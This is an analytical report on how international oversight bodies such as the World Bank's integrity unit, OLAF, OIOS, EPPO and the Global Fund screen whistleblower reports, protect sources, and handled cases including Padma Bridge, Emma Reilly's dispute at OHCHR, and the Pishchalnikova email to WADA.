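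Dubois replied on the World Bank's blog that calling the arrangement "immunity" was inaccurate. Debarment is an administrative sanction, and a firm that avoids it can still face prosecution in the countries where it does business.

This is true, but the programme's secrecy made prosecution less likely. According to the International Government Contractor article, the Bank would not disclose participants' data even if the US Department of Justice asked about companies suspected of foreign bribery. Prosecutors would have to discover the bribe independently, and few were looking for foreign bribery at the time. Frank Vogl, a founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, said that only a few of the 36 countries that had ratified the main convention against foreign bribery had investigated or prosecuted anyone. Dubois's reply has become somewhat stronger since then, because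 Britain, Brazil, France and other countries have passed tougher laws.

A better defence of the programme is that the Bank would probably never have learned of many of these bribes without it. Transparency International's *Statement on the World Bank's Voluntary Disclosure Programme* argued that contractors know at first hand which officials are corrupt, and that a safe place to report them would deter others. On this view, the Bank gives up the chance to punish one firm to act against the officials that firm bribed and the other firms involved.

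Firms implicated by a participant may also have a complaint. Under the 2023 sanctions rules, the Bank can withhold the participant's evidence from a firm it accuses, provided the firm can still respond meaningfully. Participants have an incentive to shift blame onto competitors, and an accused firm that can't see the evidence will struggle to show that a participant has done so. The disclosure terms prohibit false accusations and punish them with a ten-year debarment, but the Bank must first detect them.

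The value of the exchange depends on how many officials and firms faced consequences because of the disclosures. The Bank could publish the number of participants, tainted contracts and officials reported to governments without identifying anyone, as long as enough firms had joined.

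## Screening reports and how many are substantiated

Most reports to the five bodies never lead to an investigation. In the year to June 2025, INT opened one external investigation for every 66 complaints it received. In 2025 the Global Fund's Inspector General opened one case for every 17. These ratios depend at least as much on who writes in, what each body has the power to investigate and how many investigators it employs as on whether the reports are true, so they do not show that most sources are mistaken or lying.

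### The tests a report has to pass

The Global Fund screens reports for credibility, verifiability and materiality. A report is credible if it is plausible that the events happened and that the source knows about them. It is verifiable if investigators could find evidence to confirm or refute it, such as an invoice, a bank record or a second witness. It is material if the harm is serious enough to justify an investigation.

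Suppose three people write to the Fund about a campaign to distribute mosquito nets. The first writes that everyone in the ministry is corrupt, which may be true but gives investigators nothing to check. The second attaches a receipt showing that a driver overcharged for fuel by $15, which is easy to verify but too small to matter. The third is the only one likely to pass screening, because it names a warehouse from which 20,000 nets disappeared in March and the person who signed for them.

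Anonymity mostly affects the first two tests. Investigators normally judge credibility partly by the source's job and past conduct, and without a name they have to rely on the details in the report. An anonymous source who correctly gives a contract number and the date of a closed meeting has shown some access to the facts. That doesn't prove the accusation, because a competitor who lost the contract might know the same details.

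Materiality is harder to judge at the start, when nobody knows how much money is missing. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. In 2025 the Global Fund's Inspector General substantiated a case in which an official demanded sex from girls and young women in return for vocational training places. Another substantiated case involved collusion over a $3 million contract, which the organisation running the programme cancelled as soon as it received the allegation. The programme lost no money, but only because someone reported the scheme in time.

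According to OLAF (2026), the material it tests for "sufficient suspicion" ranges from a short anonymous email to a complete legal dossier from another authority. If the selection team thinks a report meets the test, the team proposes an investigation to the Director-General.

Under the Rome Statute, the ICC Prosecutor can investigate only if the alleged crimes fall within the Court's jurisdiction and are grave enough to justify its involvement, and if national courts are not already dealing with them genuinely. The Prosecutor can also decline if an investigation would not serve the interests of justice. These criteria are applied to a whole conflict or campaign of violence, so even an accurate report of one murder may not be enough to justify an investigation.

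Screening can keep a source waiting for weeks. The Global Fund's Inspector General took an average of 50 days to screen complaints in 2025, against a target of 60, and has begun using AI tools to help assess them.

### How many reports become investigations

The table gives the latest annual figures for each body. Percentages in the third and fourth columns are shares of the reports received.

| Body and period | Reports received | Left after a first sorting | Investigations opened | Results in the same period |
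|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT, year to June 2025 | 4,268 complaints | 371 "actionable" (8.7%) | 65 external (1.5%) | 54 external investigations completed |
| Global Fund, 2025 | 416 complaints | – | 25 (6.0%) | 27 cases closed, 14 at least partly substantiated |
| OLAF, 2025 | 4,961 pieces of information | 1,142 screenings (23%) | 254 (5.1%) | 209 investigations closed, 216 recommendations |
| OIOS, year to June 2025, without peace operations | 1,036 reports of misconduct | – | 241 (23%) | 235 investigations completed |
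| ICC Prosecutor, year to October 2024 | 74,803 submissions | About 15,000 (20%) | Not comparable | Not comparable |

INT's figures come from Mayer Brown's summary of the World Bank's annual report on its sanctions system. The Bank published that report in December 2025, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026). It was still the newest report on the World Bank's *Annual Reports* page in August 2026, so figures for the year to June 2026 may not appear until the end of 2026.

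The ICC row counts everything sent through OTPLink, including Article 15 communications, and the 15,000 figure excludes general correspondence. Dividing the number of the Prosecutor's investigations by this figure makes little sense because one ICC investigation can cover an entire war, and thousands of people may send evidence about it.

INT and OLAF both publish a figure for the stage between receiving a report and opening an investigation, which helps to show where reports drop out. INT found 8.7% of its complaints actionable, and the external investigations it opened equalled 17.5% of the actionable complaints. OLAF's completed screenings equalled 23% of the items it received, and its new investigations equalled 22% of the completed screenings.

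- INT: 8.7% × 17.5% = 1.5%
- OLAF: 23% × 22% = 5.1%

The second percentages are fairly close, so most of the gap between the two offices comes from the first sorting. INT may receive more mail that has nothing to do with misconduct in Bank projects. The comparison is rough, since "actionable" at INT and "screened" at OLAF mean different things.

The share of reports a body appears to investigate depends on which figures it publicises. In its press release about 2025, OLAF (2026) gave the 1,142 screenings and the 254 investigations but not the 4,961 incoming items. A reader could conclude that OLAF investigates more than a fifth of what it receives, when the true share is about a twentieth.

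OLAF's rate has been fairly steady. OLAF reports opening 230 investigations after 1,138 screenings in 2024, or 20%. INT's figures cover a longer period. The 2020 figures come from the law firm King & Spalding, the 2022 figures from the World Bank, and those for the last two years from Mayer Brown.

| Year to June | Complaints to INT | External investigations opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,958 | 46 | 1.6% |
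| 2022 | 3,380 | 48 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 4,984 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 4,268 | 65 | 1.5% |

Between 2020 and 2024, complaints rose by 68% but new investigations by only 22%. The next year, complaints fell by 14% and new investigations rose by 16%. The number of investigations doesn't seem to follow the number of complaints very closely. Two explanations fit these totals. One is that most of the extra complaints were irrelevant. Another is that INT has enough staff for perhaps 50 or 60 new investigations a year and picks the best reports, in which case it turned away some good ones in 2024.

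### Why the bodies cannot be ranked

OIOS investigates 23% of the reports it receives and INT investigates 1.5%, but these rates do not directly measure how receptive each office is or how reliable its sources are.

A report that a body doesn't investigate may still be true. According to OIOS, it referred 508 of its 1,036 reports (49%) to other parts of the UN Secretariat or redirected them to other organisations. It filed another 250 for information and was still reviewing 37. If a staff member writes to OIOS about a colleague's rudeness and OIOS sends the complaint to the colleague's department, the channel has arguably worked. The OLAF Supervisory Committee has also considered whether OLAF is the right body to handle harassment cases. It examined 20 that OLAF had declined to investigate between 2018 and 2023, along with nine that OLAF had investigated.

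The bodies also deal with different kinds of wrongdoing. INT's external investigations concern misconduct by firms, such as fraud and collusion. Of the 176 investigations OIOS completed at the UN Secretariat, it listed 39 under procurement and 135 under "organizational culture", which includes staff misconduct. A report that a named supervisor harassed someone on a particular day is probably easier to assess than a report that three companies secretly agreed on their bids.

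Staffing makes a difference too. A 2023 analysis found critical gaps in OIOS's investigative staff. The General Assembly then approved more posts, but hiring restrictions were still delaying most of the recruitment in 2025. OLAF has lost 110 permanent posts in 15 years. Since OLAF may consider its resources when deciding whether to open a case, a budget cut can lower the share of reports it investigates, even if the reports are as good as before.

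Some investigations did not start with a report from a source. The Global Fund's Inspector General opened two of its 25 new cases after a pilot review of procurement risks it had carried out on its own initiative. It wants to do more of this, partly to depend less on whistleblowers. OLAF opened 51 investigations in 2025 to complement criminal inquiries by EPPO. Counting such cases overstates how often reports lead to investigations. Without the two from the procurement review, the Global Fund's rate falls from 6.0% to 5.5%.

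The cases that a body closes in one year mostly come from reports it received earlier. OIOS investigations took 11.4 months on average. The Global Fund's Inspector General took an average of 33 months to produce a draft report for publication, so many of the complaints behind its 2025 reports date from 2022 or before. To calculate a proper success rate, a body would have to follow every report it received in one year until the last case closed. None of the annual figures here were calculated this way.

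### What a substantiation rate measures

The Global Fund's Inspector General substantiated at least part of 14 of the 27 cases it closed in 2025, or 52%, against a target of 70%. The office explained that many of the cases it closed were old ones it had accepted before it improved its screening. The count is uncertain because elsewhere in the same annual report the office lists 23 older cases and six new ones as closed in 2025. That makes 29 cases, which would lower the rate to 48%.

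The organisations that run the grants led the investigations in eight of the 14 substantiated cases, under the Inspector General's supervision. At the end of 2025, such organisations were handling 18 of the office's 38 active cases. This saves the Fund's investigators a lot of work, but the people judging an allegation may be colleagues of the people it concerns.

A target of 70% gives the office a reason to avoid uncertain cases. Suppose it has 20 well-documented reports, each with an 80% chance of proving true, and 20 vaguer ones, each with a 30% chance (these figures are invented). If it investigates only the first group, it can expect to substantiate 16 of 20 cases, or 80%, and meet its target. If it investigates both, it can expect to substantiate 22 of 40, or 55%, and miss the target despite uncovering six more cases of wrongdoing. Whether those six are worth 20 more investigations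 depends on how much harm they involve, which the rate doesn't measure.

The rate can also rise because a body starts counting later in the process. EPPO's prosecutors obtained convictions in 159 of 168 final court decisions in 2025, or 95%, but they had already screened and investigated these cases and considered them strong enough for court.

An allegation can be true even if investigators cannot substantiate it. In Malawi, the Global Fund's Inspector General found that a supplier had issued fake invoices for vehicles during anti-malaria spraying campaigns, and that finance staff at the grant recipient had made fraudulent payments. But the recipient's records were so poor that investigators could not determine whether other spending on vehicles was legitimate. If a source had correctly reported fraud in that other spending, the office could not have substantiated the claim.

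If the office eventually substantiates 52% of the 25 cases it opened in 2025, it will have 13 substantiated cases from 416 complaints, or about 3%. Nobody knows how many of the other complaints were true. If the office wrongly rejected just 5% of the 391 complaints that did not match a new case, it missed about 20 serious cases, more than the 13 it would have substantiated. A body could estimate this error by having a second team investigate a random sample of rejected reports each year. A sample of 30 or 40 would cost little and would be much more informative than a target for the cases that the office chose to open.

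### Private and official sources

EPPO publishes an unusually useful table of reports and cases by type of source. These are the figures from EPPO (2026) for 2025.

| Source | Reports received | Cases opened | Cases as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private parties | 4,629 | 208 | 4.5% |
| National authorities | 2,107 | 1,661 | 79% |
| EU bodies | 143 | 102 | 71% |
| EPPO's own initiative | 87 | 59 | 68% |
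| Total | 6,966 | 2,030 | 29% |

On these figures, a report from a national authority is about 17 times as likely to lead to a case as one from a private party. According to the table's notes, the private total includes 428 repeat reports and 442 from private parties in countries outside EPPO's jurisdiction, such as EU states that have not joined it. Excluding those 870 reports, and assuming none of them led to a case, raises the private rate to 5.5% and narrows the gap slightly.

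According to the notes, the cases opened include some from earlier years that EPPO processed in 2025. This is why Belgium could open 12 cases from national authorities after receiving only 11 reports from them that year. The percentages are therefore ratios between two annual totals, not true success rates. They can also change quickly. EPPO received 6% more reports than in 2024 but opened almost 35% more cases, an increase it attributes mostly to better cooperation with national authorities and its own decision to target criminal organisations.

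Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to explain. A more likely reason is that national authorities screen out weak reports before writing to EPPO, whereas EPPO has to screen private reports itself. A customs office or tax inspector typically examines the documents first and knows which crimes EPPO can prosecute. A member of the public may write because EPPO is the only European prosecutor they have heard of.

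When another organisation screens allegations, the screening can fail without the investigators noticing. In Ghana, two organisations that managed Global Fund grants received allegations of sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment and looked into them themselves. They did not tell the Fund, although its rules required them to, so the Fund could not check whether the victims were getting adequate support and protection. If a body relied only on official reports because of their higher success rate, it would lose its main way of learning about allegations that officials had not reported.

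Official sources can also lose their advantage after the first sorting. OLAF began 16 screenings in 2025 on information from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, and opened four investigations, or 25%. That is only slightly above the 22% for all its screenings, though 16 screenings are too few to prove much. OLAF has also noticed a significant increase in information from private sources, often with detailed, well-supported claims, mainly about customs, VAT and online trade.

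The rate for private reports also varies a lot by country. EPPO opened 12 cases from 19 private reports in Belgium, but only nine from 64 in Bulgaria. "Private parties" is a broad category that could include a company's accountant, a competitor who lost a tender, and someone who read about a fraud in the newspaper. The accountant's report might be far more valuable than the group's average.

Screening reports may be worthwhile even if few lead to a case. EPPO received 22 private reports for each case it opened from them. If a first reading takes two hours, each case requires about 45 hours of reading. EPPO's 3,602 active cases involve estimated damage of €67.27 billion, or nearly €19 million each on average. A few very large VAT and customs frauds probably raise this average, and the typical private report may concern much less. But a case would need to recover only a few thousand euros to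 cover the cost of the reading, though not of the investigation that follows.

None of these figures separates anonymous reports from signed ones, so they don't show whether anonymous sources are less reliable. To find out, a body would have to publish, for each group, how many reports it received, found to be within its mandate, investigated and substantiated. Even then, a lower substantiation rate for anonymous reports would be hard to interpret. It could mean that people are more careless when they don't sign their names, that investigators couldn't ask them questions, or that investigators gave unsigned reports stricter preliminary checks, as OLAF did before 2010. The fairest comparison would be between anonymous and named sources who answered investigators' questions.

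### The Padma Bridge tips

The value of a tip depends heavily on how the source learned of the wrongdoing. A Canadian criminal case over the Padma Bridge in Bangladesh shows what can happen when investigators rely on people who had only secondhand information.

The World Bank agreed in 2011 to lend $1.2 billion towards the roughly $2.9 billion bridge project. The Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin was competing for the contract to supervise construction. INT received emails from several people alleging corruption in the award of that contract, and shared the emails and its own findings with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. An officer used this information in sworn applications to tap the suspects' phones. The court approved the applications, and prosecutors later charged several people with conspiring to bribe Bangladeshi officials.

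The defendants challenged the wiretaps and asked to see INT's files, which might have shown that the tips were unreliable. The trial judge ordered INT to produce them. In *World Bank Group v. Wallace* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada overturned that order, holding that the Bank's founding treaty protects its archives and that the Bank had not given up this protection by sharing some documents with the police. The Court also considered the files irrelevant, because the challenge depended on whether the officer had good reason to rely on the information at the time, which could not be determined from INT's other documents.

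INT kept its files, but the prosecution still failed. In *R. v. Wallace* (2017), Justice Ian Nordheimer of the Ontario Superior Court found that the tips in the wiretap applications amounted to "speculation, gossip and rumour". He excluded the recordings, which left prosecutors with no realistic chance of a conviction, and the court acquitted the three remaining defendants in February 2017.

The World Bank had already cancelled its loan in 2012, citing credible evidence of a corruption conspiracy. In 2013 a subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin accepted a debarment of up to ten years in a settlement that also covered misconduct on another project. Bangladesh built the bridge with its own money and opened it in 2022. The court excluded the main evidence and never decided whether anyone had planned a bribe, so the acquittals do not prove that the Bank was wrong, although many people in Bangladesh took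 them as proof. The acquitted men were still entitled to the verdict, and the company's settlement does not show that they were guilty.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Debot* (1989), Canadian courts consider whether a tip is compelling, whether its source is credible, and whether the police corroborated it before they acted. The Global Fund's tests are similar, but because it is deciding whether to start an investigation, it asks whether investigators could verify a report, while a court reviewing a wiretap asks whether the police had already done so. A tip can therefore be good enough for INT to open an investigation but too weak to justify a wiretap.

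Several tips can also look like more evidence than they are, because emails repeating one rumour might look identical to emails from independent witnesses. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a company is paying bribes, and that a tip is three times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent (these numbers are invented). The odds of guilt start at 1 to 9. Four sources who each saw something different would multiply the odds by 3 four times, to 81 to 9, or a 90% chance of guilt. But if all four had heard the same rumour from the same person, investigators should multiply the odds by 3 only once, to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

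Investigators can often tell first-hand knowledge from hearsay by asking "Did you see this yourself?" and "Who told you?" This is another reason to have a channel for questioning anonymous sources. When INT passes a tip to the police, it could mark which statements are first-hand, which are hearsay and which it has checked. Otherwise an officer may swear to something that a World Bank investigator heard from a source who had heard it from someone else.

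Second-hand tips are still useful. An employee who hears about a bribe may be able to name the person who saw it, and an engineer who never worked on a concealed AI training run might know which team did. The safest way to use such a tip is to start with the least intrusive check available. If INT heard a rumour about a tender, it could use its inspection rights to examine the bids and the evaluators' scores. If the documents supported the rumour, the police would have stronger evidence to show a judge.

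## Keeping the source's identity from employers and governments

When investigators pass a tip to another authority, they may also pass on the source's name, or enough detail for someone to guess it. Confidentiality therefore depends on everyone who handles the case, including people outside the office that promised it.

### Promises and where they stop

OLAF treats reports "in strictest confidence", according to its Supervisory Committee, but its guarantee of anonymity ends when it refers a case. The disciplinary authority for misconduct by a European Commission official is the Commission's own Investigation and Disciplinary Office. If the source also works for the Commission, the file may therefore reach the source's employer.

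The World Bank's INT makes a stronger promise of confidentiality, but only to people who ask to be confidential witnesses. Everyone else gets "appropriate confidentiality". Employees who don't know about this option could miss the stronger protection, so offering it to everyone who gives their name would be safer. The Bank's guidance gives no point at which the stronger promise ends.

INT also has a legal advantage because a treaty protects the Bank's archives. In the Padma Bridge case, however, this protection covered only the files that INT had kept, and INT had already sent emails from its sources to the police.

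The UN's 1994 bulletin requires officials to get the source's consent before releasing their name for legal or disciplinary proceedings. More people may still learn the name for the source's own benefit, because OIOS informs the UN Ethics Office if it thinks a source risks retaliation, according to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023). The UN's 2008 rules on harassment gave witnesses more limited protection, since investigators could withhold their names from the accused at the start of an inquiry but the rules did not guarantee that the names would be withheld permanently.

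The Global Fund's contractor does not give the Inspector General the personal details of people who report online, but the organisations that run the grants handle almost half of the office's cases. The office must tell these organisations enough about an allegation to let them investigate, and colleagues of the accused may recognise the source from the details. At the ICC, the defence normally learns a witness's identity before the witness testifies, even if the identity is never made public.

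The risk of exposure rises with each person who learns the source's name. If each person had an independent 2% chance of revealing it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of *n* people would do so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five people and 33% for 20. A single referral to a ministry or a police force could easily add 15 people.

### Confirming activists' names to China

A long dispute at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) concerned a government's questions about the names of activists who planned to attend public meetings. The activists were participants, not informants to whom investigators had promised secrecy.

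OHCHR provides the staff for the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva three times a year. Campaign groups with UN status can register delegates to attend and speak. Before the early 2013 session, a government emailed the office a list of several people and asked whether they would attend. Staff confirmed that several activists would, including one whose husband was in prison.

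OHCHR has acknowledged answering governments' questions about whether NGO delegates would attend a session. *Does OHCHR Enable China's Harassment of Dissidents?*, by UN Watch, a campaign group that monitors the UN, quotes the office's February 2017 press release. In it, OHCHR said that governments, particularly China's, regularly asked whether "particular NGO delegates are attending the forthcoming session". The Chinese delegation typically supplied the names, and the office confirmed them.

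Emma Reilly, a British and Irish lawyer who worked at the office, objected to this practice. She and the office disagree about which governments benefited, whether it was dangerous and when it stopped.

OHCHR described the practice as a limited service to states in general. In *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People's Republic of China (PRC)*, written evidence to the UK Parliament, Reilly called it a secret exception for China dating from at least 2006. She recalled taking part in discussions about refusing Türkiye the same information before a session in September 2012. She also argued that the Council's rules required states to make such requests publicly.

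The office's main argument about the danger was that the Council meets in public and broadcasts its sessions. OHCHR (2017) added, in a letter to UN Watch, that the activists in the 2013 case had announced their plans in a press release on 27 December 2012, two months before the session. Radio Free Asia's *Former UN Official Calls For Probe of Rights Body Confirming Dissident Testimonies* quotes a UN official's statement that the office knew of no evidence "whatsoever" that its actions had harmed any participant.

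The press release is a good answer in the case of the activists who issued it, but others kept their plans quiet. One activist, whose name the Dispute Tribunal withheld, testified that he publicised his appearances only after a session ended, so that nobody could use his family against him beforehand. In 2012, he said, the authorities tried to stop him from attending a session by pressuring his brother. From February to June 2019, they confined his brother to one city. The UN did not seriously challenge this evidence.

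His testimony shows why advance notice matters. A government that learns of an activist's planned speech weeks ahead can pressure relatives to prevent it, rather than only punish them afterwards. The testimony does not prove that a confirmation from OHCHR led to the pressure on his brother, since the authorities could have learned of his plans in other ways. Reilly went further in her evidence to Parliament, writing that police had visited, detained or tortured relatives of people whose names the office had confirmed, and that some relatives had died in detention.

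According to TRT World, the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa, who testified in support of Reilly, said that police had tried to remove his group from the Council's meeting room in 2013, and he blamed the Chinese authorities.

The two sides also disagree about whether the practice ended in 2015. Lew's *What to do when the UN human rights office may have violated* reports that in November 2020 an OHCHR spokesman, Rupert Colville, said it had, calling it a "discontinued historical practice". Reilly says it continued. She told the Dispute Tribunal that the UN's lawyers had said at earlier hearings that it had not ceased. She then checked documents from 2019 and concluded that the office was still confirming names. In her evidence to Parliament, she also quoted a 2019 statement by the head of the branch that serves the Council, who said that staff publicly denied having the names, although "we do have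 access to all the information we want".

The UN's public statements have not settled the matter. In March 2021, four months after Colville described the practice as over, the Secretary-General's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, rejected Reilly's account. He said that "at no time has any activist been placed at risk" by the office's responses to such inquiries, according to Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China*. The 2023 judgment did not decide whether the practice had continued after 2015.

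### Reilly's complaints and the leak of her case

Unlike the activists, Reilly was a source. She first reported the practice in February 2013. She testified that the head of her branch avoided her and that his supervisor told her to trust his political judgement. She went to OIOS in 2013 and 2015, but it refused to investigate. Between 2014 and 2018 she also told two deputy high commissioners, a new High Commissioner and the Secretary-General. The UN did not challenge this account.

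The Dispute Tribunal found evidence that the UN had never investigated the practice. A panel examined her complaints in 2019, but a senior official in New York had limited its scope to harassment and abuse of authority. One panel member told her by email that the panel would not deal with the disclosures to the Chinese delegation.

According to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2020), a UN ethics reviewer concluded in 2017 that confirming the names was not misconduct, because it was within the branch head's authority and senior leaders knew about it. Reilly's reports about the practice therefore did not entitle her to protection. But an authorised practice can still be dangerous, and under this reasoning, someone who reports a harmful policy has less protection if more managers have approved it.

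Reilly's own complaints then became public. In July 2016 she had asked the Ethics Office to protect her from retaliation, and it had replied in a confidential memorandum that October. In January 2017 a journalist emailed leaked documents about the case to her. On 1 February the news site Inner City Press published the memorandum.

Reilly blamed the Ethics Office for the leak, but its director thought the documents were unlikely to have come from there. The director then withdrew from the case, saying that Reilly's complaint about the leak had created a conflict of interest. Reilly had to start again with a reviewer from another UN agency, who took until April to reach a decision.

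OHCHR responded to the articles within a day. Its press release did not name Reilly, but it mentioned the articles that did. It said that the staff member had "never faced reprisals" and that two investigations had found her claims unsubstantiated. Reilly argued that this breached the confidentiality of her complaints.

In *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2022), the UN Appeals Tribunal held that the office had revealed no more than it needed to answer serious public allegations. It also upheld a lower tribunal's ruling that an investigation's findings were no longer confidential once the investigation had ended without disciplinary measures and its subjects knew the result. The lower tribunal had found one inaccuracy, which it considered minor: one of the investigations had in fact confirmed that Reilly's supervisors mishandled her performance appraisal.

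The ruling takes a narrow view of confidentiality. It allows an employer to say publicly that a source's claims were unsubstantiated, at least if someone else has already published her name. But a source may want secrecy most after her complaint has failed, because she still has to work with the people she accused.

Reilly also alleged that the branch head had questioned colleagues to find out who had filed a report with OIOS in 2015. Three ethics reviews of her 2016 request found no prima facie case of retaliation, meaning no initial grounds to think that a protected report had contributed to the treatment she complained of. Whether or not the branch head questioned colleagues, a manager who learns that a report exists can look for its author without seeing the investigators' files.

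### Dismissal and the tribunals

In June 2020 a UN under-secretary-general told Reilly that she was not authorised to contact member states or the media about her complaints. Reilly considered the instruction illegal. By April 2021 she had written to representatives of the EU, the United States, Ireland, Austria and Switzerland, given at least ten interviews and posted or shared more than 300 tweets.

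In August 2021 her supporters asked the Secretary-General to suspend action against her and allow an independent investigation of her original concerns (Whistleblowing International Network, *Open letter to United Nations Secretary-General Mr António Guterres*, 2021). The UN dismissed her that November, with pay in place of notice and half the usual termination payment.

Two years later the Dispute Tribunal upheld the dismissal but found that part of her conduct was protected. UN policy protects staff who report outside the organisation if they meet three conditions:

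- The report must be necessary to avoid serious harm, such as a significant threat to public safety, or a breach of the law.
- Internal channels must be unusable. One way to show this is that the UN has failed for six months to tell the person in writing what is happening with an earlier report.
- The person must not accept payment or any other benefit for the report.

The tribunal found that Reilly's letters to governments and the EU met all three conditions. The UN had argued that she could no longer report externally after the June 2020 instruction, but the judge held that management could not remove the protection by telling her to stop. However, the judge considered the interviews and tweets a public campaign to damage the UN, which included accusations of complicity in genocide and calls for donors to withhold money. The judge ruled that this campaign was serious misconduct and justified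 her dismissal.

The judge also found two faults in the investigation of Reilly. The UN had appointed an investigator despite an appeals board's earlier finding that this person had abused a disciplinary inquiry to retaliate against someone. The investigators also interviewed none of Reilly's witnesses and did not consider her reasons for speaking out. The judge decided that neither fault had affected the outcome, because the tribunal had since considered her arguments itself.

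Reilly told Parliament that the judge had confirmed the policy was dangerous. The judgment was more cautious, referring to "an allegedly dangerous practice" and finding that Reilly saw her letters as necessary to prevent harm. She did not appeal, because she thought the judge had stated the UN's rules correctly, although she considers them indefensible.

Her other cases had mixed results. The table includes a 2019 ruling described by the South China Morning Post and two appeals from 2025. One is the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, and the United Nations has published a summary of the other.

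| Year | Tribunal | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dispute | The UN's failure to act on her complaint | Unlawful |
| 2020 | Dispute | Handling of her 2016 request for protection | Claims rejected; upheld on appeal in 2021 |
| 2021 | Dispute | Harassment inquiry and 2017 press release | $3,000, because investigators had not interviewed a witness; press release lawful |
| 2022 | Appeals | The same inquiry and press release | Press release lawful; parts of the harassment case sent back |
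| 2023 | Dispute | Her dismissal | Lawful, but her letters to governments were protected |
| 2025 | Appeals | Refusal to accept a 2020 review that found a prima facie case of retaliation | Appeal dismissed |
| 2025 | Appeals | Handling of her complaints against two officials | Appeal dismissed |

None of these rulings decided whether the office should have confirmed the names. The tribunals hear employment disputes, and the Appeals Tribunal held in 2022 that a staff member's general concern about the legality of UN actions does not entitle her to have them reviewed. The activists are not UN staff, so they could not bring such a case either.

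*New UN report highlights China's alleged targeting of human rights activists*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a UN report covering the year to May 2025 that lists new allegations of reprisals in two dozen countries. These include cases involving two Hong Kong democracy activists and a Uyghur linguist. The consortium's own investigation found that suspected proxies for the Chinese government had watched or harassed activists at the UN in Geneva.

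### When a member state asks for a name

Any organization that depends on states for money, visas or access can expect questions like the ones China asked. An official who refuses still has to work with the same diplomats, while the person named may never learn that anyone asked. The official therefore has a reason to see answering as a small courtesy, especially if earlier officials answered.

The consequences would be worse for an informant than for an activist. The activists' attendance would become public when the session opened, so the office revealed it only a few weeks early. An informant's identity may need to stay secret for decades. Even if an AI inspectorate shared no documents with a government, it could permanently expose one of the government's engineers by disclosing that the engineer had an appointment.

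Staff would also have to give the same refusal for every name they are asked about, including those of people they have never heard of. If a government sends the inspectorate ten names and asks which of these people have been in contact, staff who answer "no" for nine and decline to comment on the tenth have identified the source.

A fixed rule would also protect the staff, who could tell a diplomat they had no discretion. The inspectorate could log every request and tell all its members how many came from each state. At OHCHR, by contrast, a branch head made the decision, and Reilly's complaints went to managers who already knew about the practice or to offices that declined to examine it.

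### The Pishchalnikova email

In December 2012 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets anti-doping rules for Olympic sport, received an email from Darya Pishchalnikova, a Russian discus thrower who had won a silver medal at the London Olympics four months earlier. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Even with a confession of cheating, the world's doping watchdog did nothing* (2016), she wrote that she had taken banned drugs on instructions from Russian sports and anti-doping officials. She also accused Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, of replacing athletes' urine samples with clean ones. She said she had proof and wanted to cooperate.

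A WADA lawyer sent the email to three senior officials and described the accusations as "relatively precise". WADA did not open an investigation, and the email reached the Russian athletics federation.

Accounts differ on who sent it there. The New York Times report carried by the Anchorage Daily News said WADA had sent the email to Russian sports officials. WADA told the Sports Integrity Initiative that it had followed protocol by forwarding her information to the IAAF, the world athletics federation, and that the IAAF had passed it to the Russians. Either way, WADA gave up control of an email accusing Russian officials by sending it to the organisation that oversaw Russian athletics. The IAAF was not a safe recipient either. In 2014 a German television documentary implicated one of its vice-presidents in the cover-up.

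Four months after Pishchalnikova wrote to WADA, the Russian federation banned her for ten years. The people who decided her punishment belonged to the system she had accused. But the ban alone does not prove retaliation, because she had confessed to doping and had already served a suspension over a manipulated urine sample in 2008.

WADA said it did not then consider itself capable of conducting investigations, although it had hired an investigator, Jack Robertson, in 2011. This may explain why it wanted another organisation to handle the case, but not why that organisation needed her email. WADA had recently flagged suspicious results at Rodchenkov's laboratory and could have raised them with the IAAF without mentioning her.

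Another Russian source, Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, said he sent WADA about 200 emails and often received only an acknowledgement. Robertson eventually leaked information to the journalist who made the German documentary, according to several people at WADA. WADA commissioned an independent inquiry within days of the broadcast. The inquiry's 2015 report accused Russia of widespread state-supported doping, but left out Pishchalnikova's email and what WADA had done with it.

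WADA's main rule change was a new anti-doping code, approved in 2013, that gave the agency explicit power to investigate from 2015. This removed its stated reason for forwarding a report like Pishchalnikova's, but it does not stop staff from forwarding a source's name. To prevent that, WADA would also need a rule requiring staff to check whom a report accuses before sending it anywhere, and to remove anything that identifies the source unless the source agrees to share it.

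## Protection from retaliation at the United Nations

Once a manager knows or guesses who made a report, confidentiality does little for the source. The organisation must then stop the manager from retaliating or repair the damage afterwards. At the UN, the Ethics Office is mainly responsible for this. It had 12 posts in 2025 and covered about 46,800 people. The rules on retaliation date from December 2005. Secretary-General António Guterres replaced them in January 2017 and revised the new rules that November. The current bulletin is the United Nations' *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, 2017).

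### Who can ask for protection

The policy protects UN staff on any kind of contract, interns, UN Volunteers, and individual contractors and consultants. They qualify by reporting misconduct or by cooperating with an authorised audit or investigation. The UN calls both "protected activity".

To qualify for protection, a report must concern either a staff member's breach of UN rules or wrongdoing by anyone that would clearly harm the UN's interests, operations or governance. The source must report the misconduct in good faith within six years of learning of it, and supply enough information to support a reasonable belief that it happened. A source who turns out to be wrong can still be protected, but spreading unsubstantiated rumours is not protected.

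The source must also choose the right recipient: OIOS, the head of human resources, the head of the department concerned, or an official whose job is to receive reports of sexual exploitation. Staff who report outside the UN have to meet the three stricter conditions that the Dispute Tribunal applied to Emma Reilly's letters to governments. One of these is that internal channels are unusable. A source can meet it by showing that the UN has been silent for six months, that they have reason to fear retaliation from the person who would receive the report, or that evidence would probably disappear.

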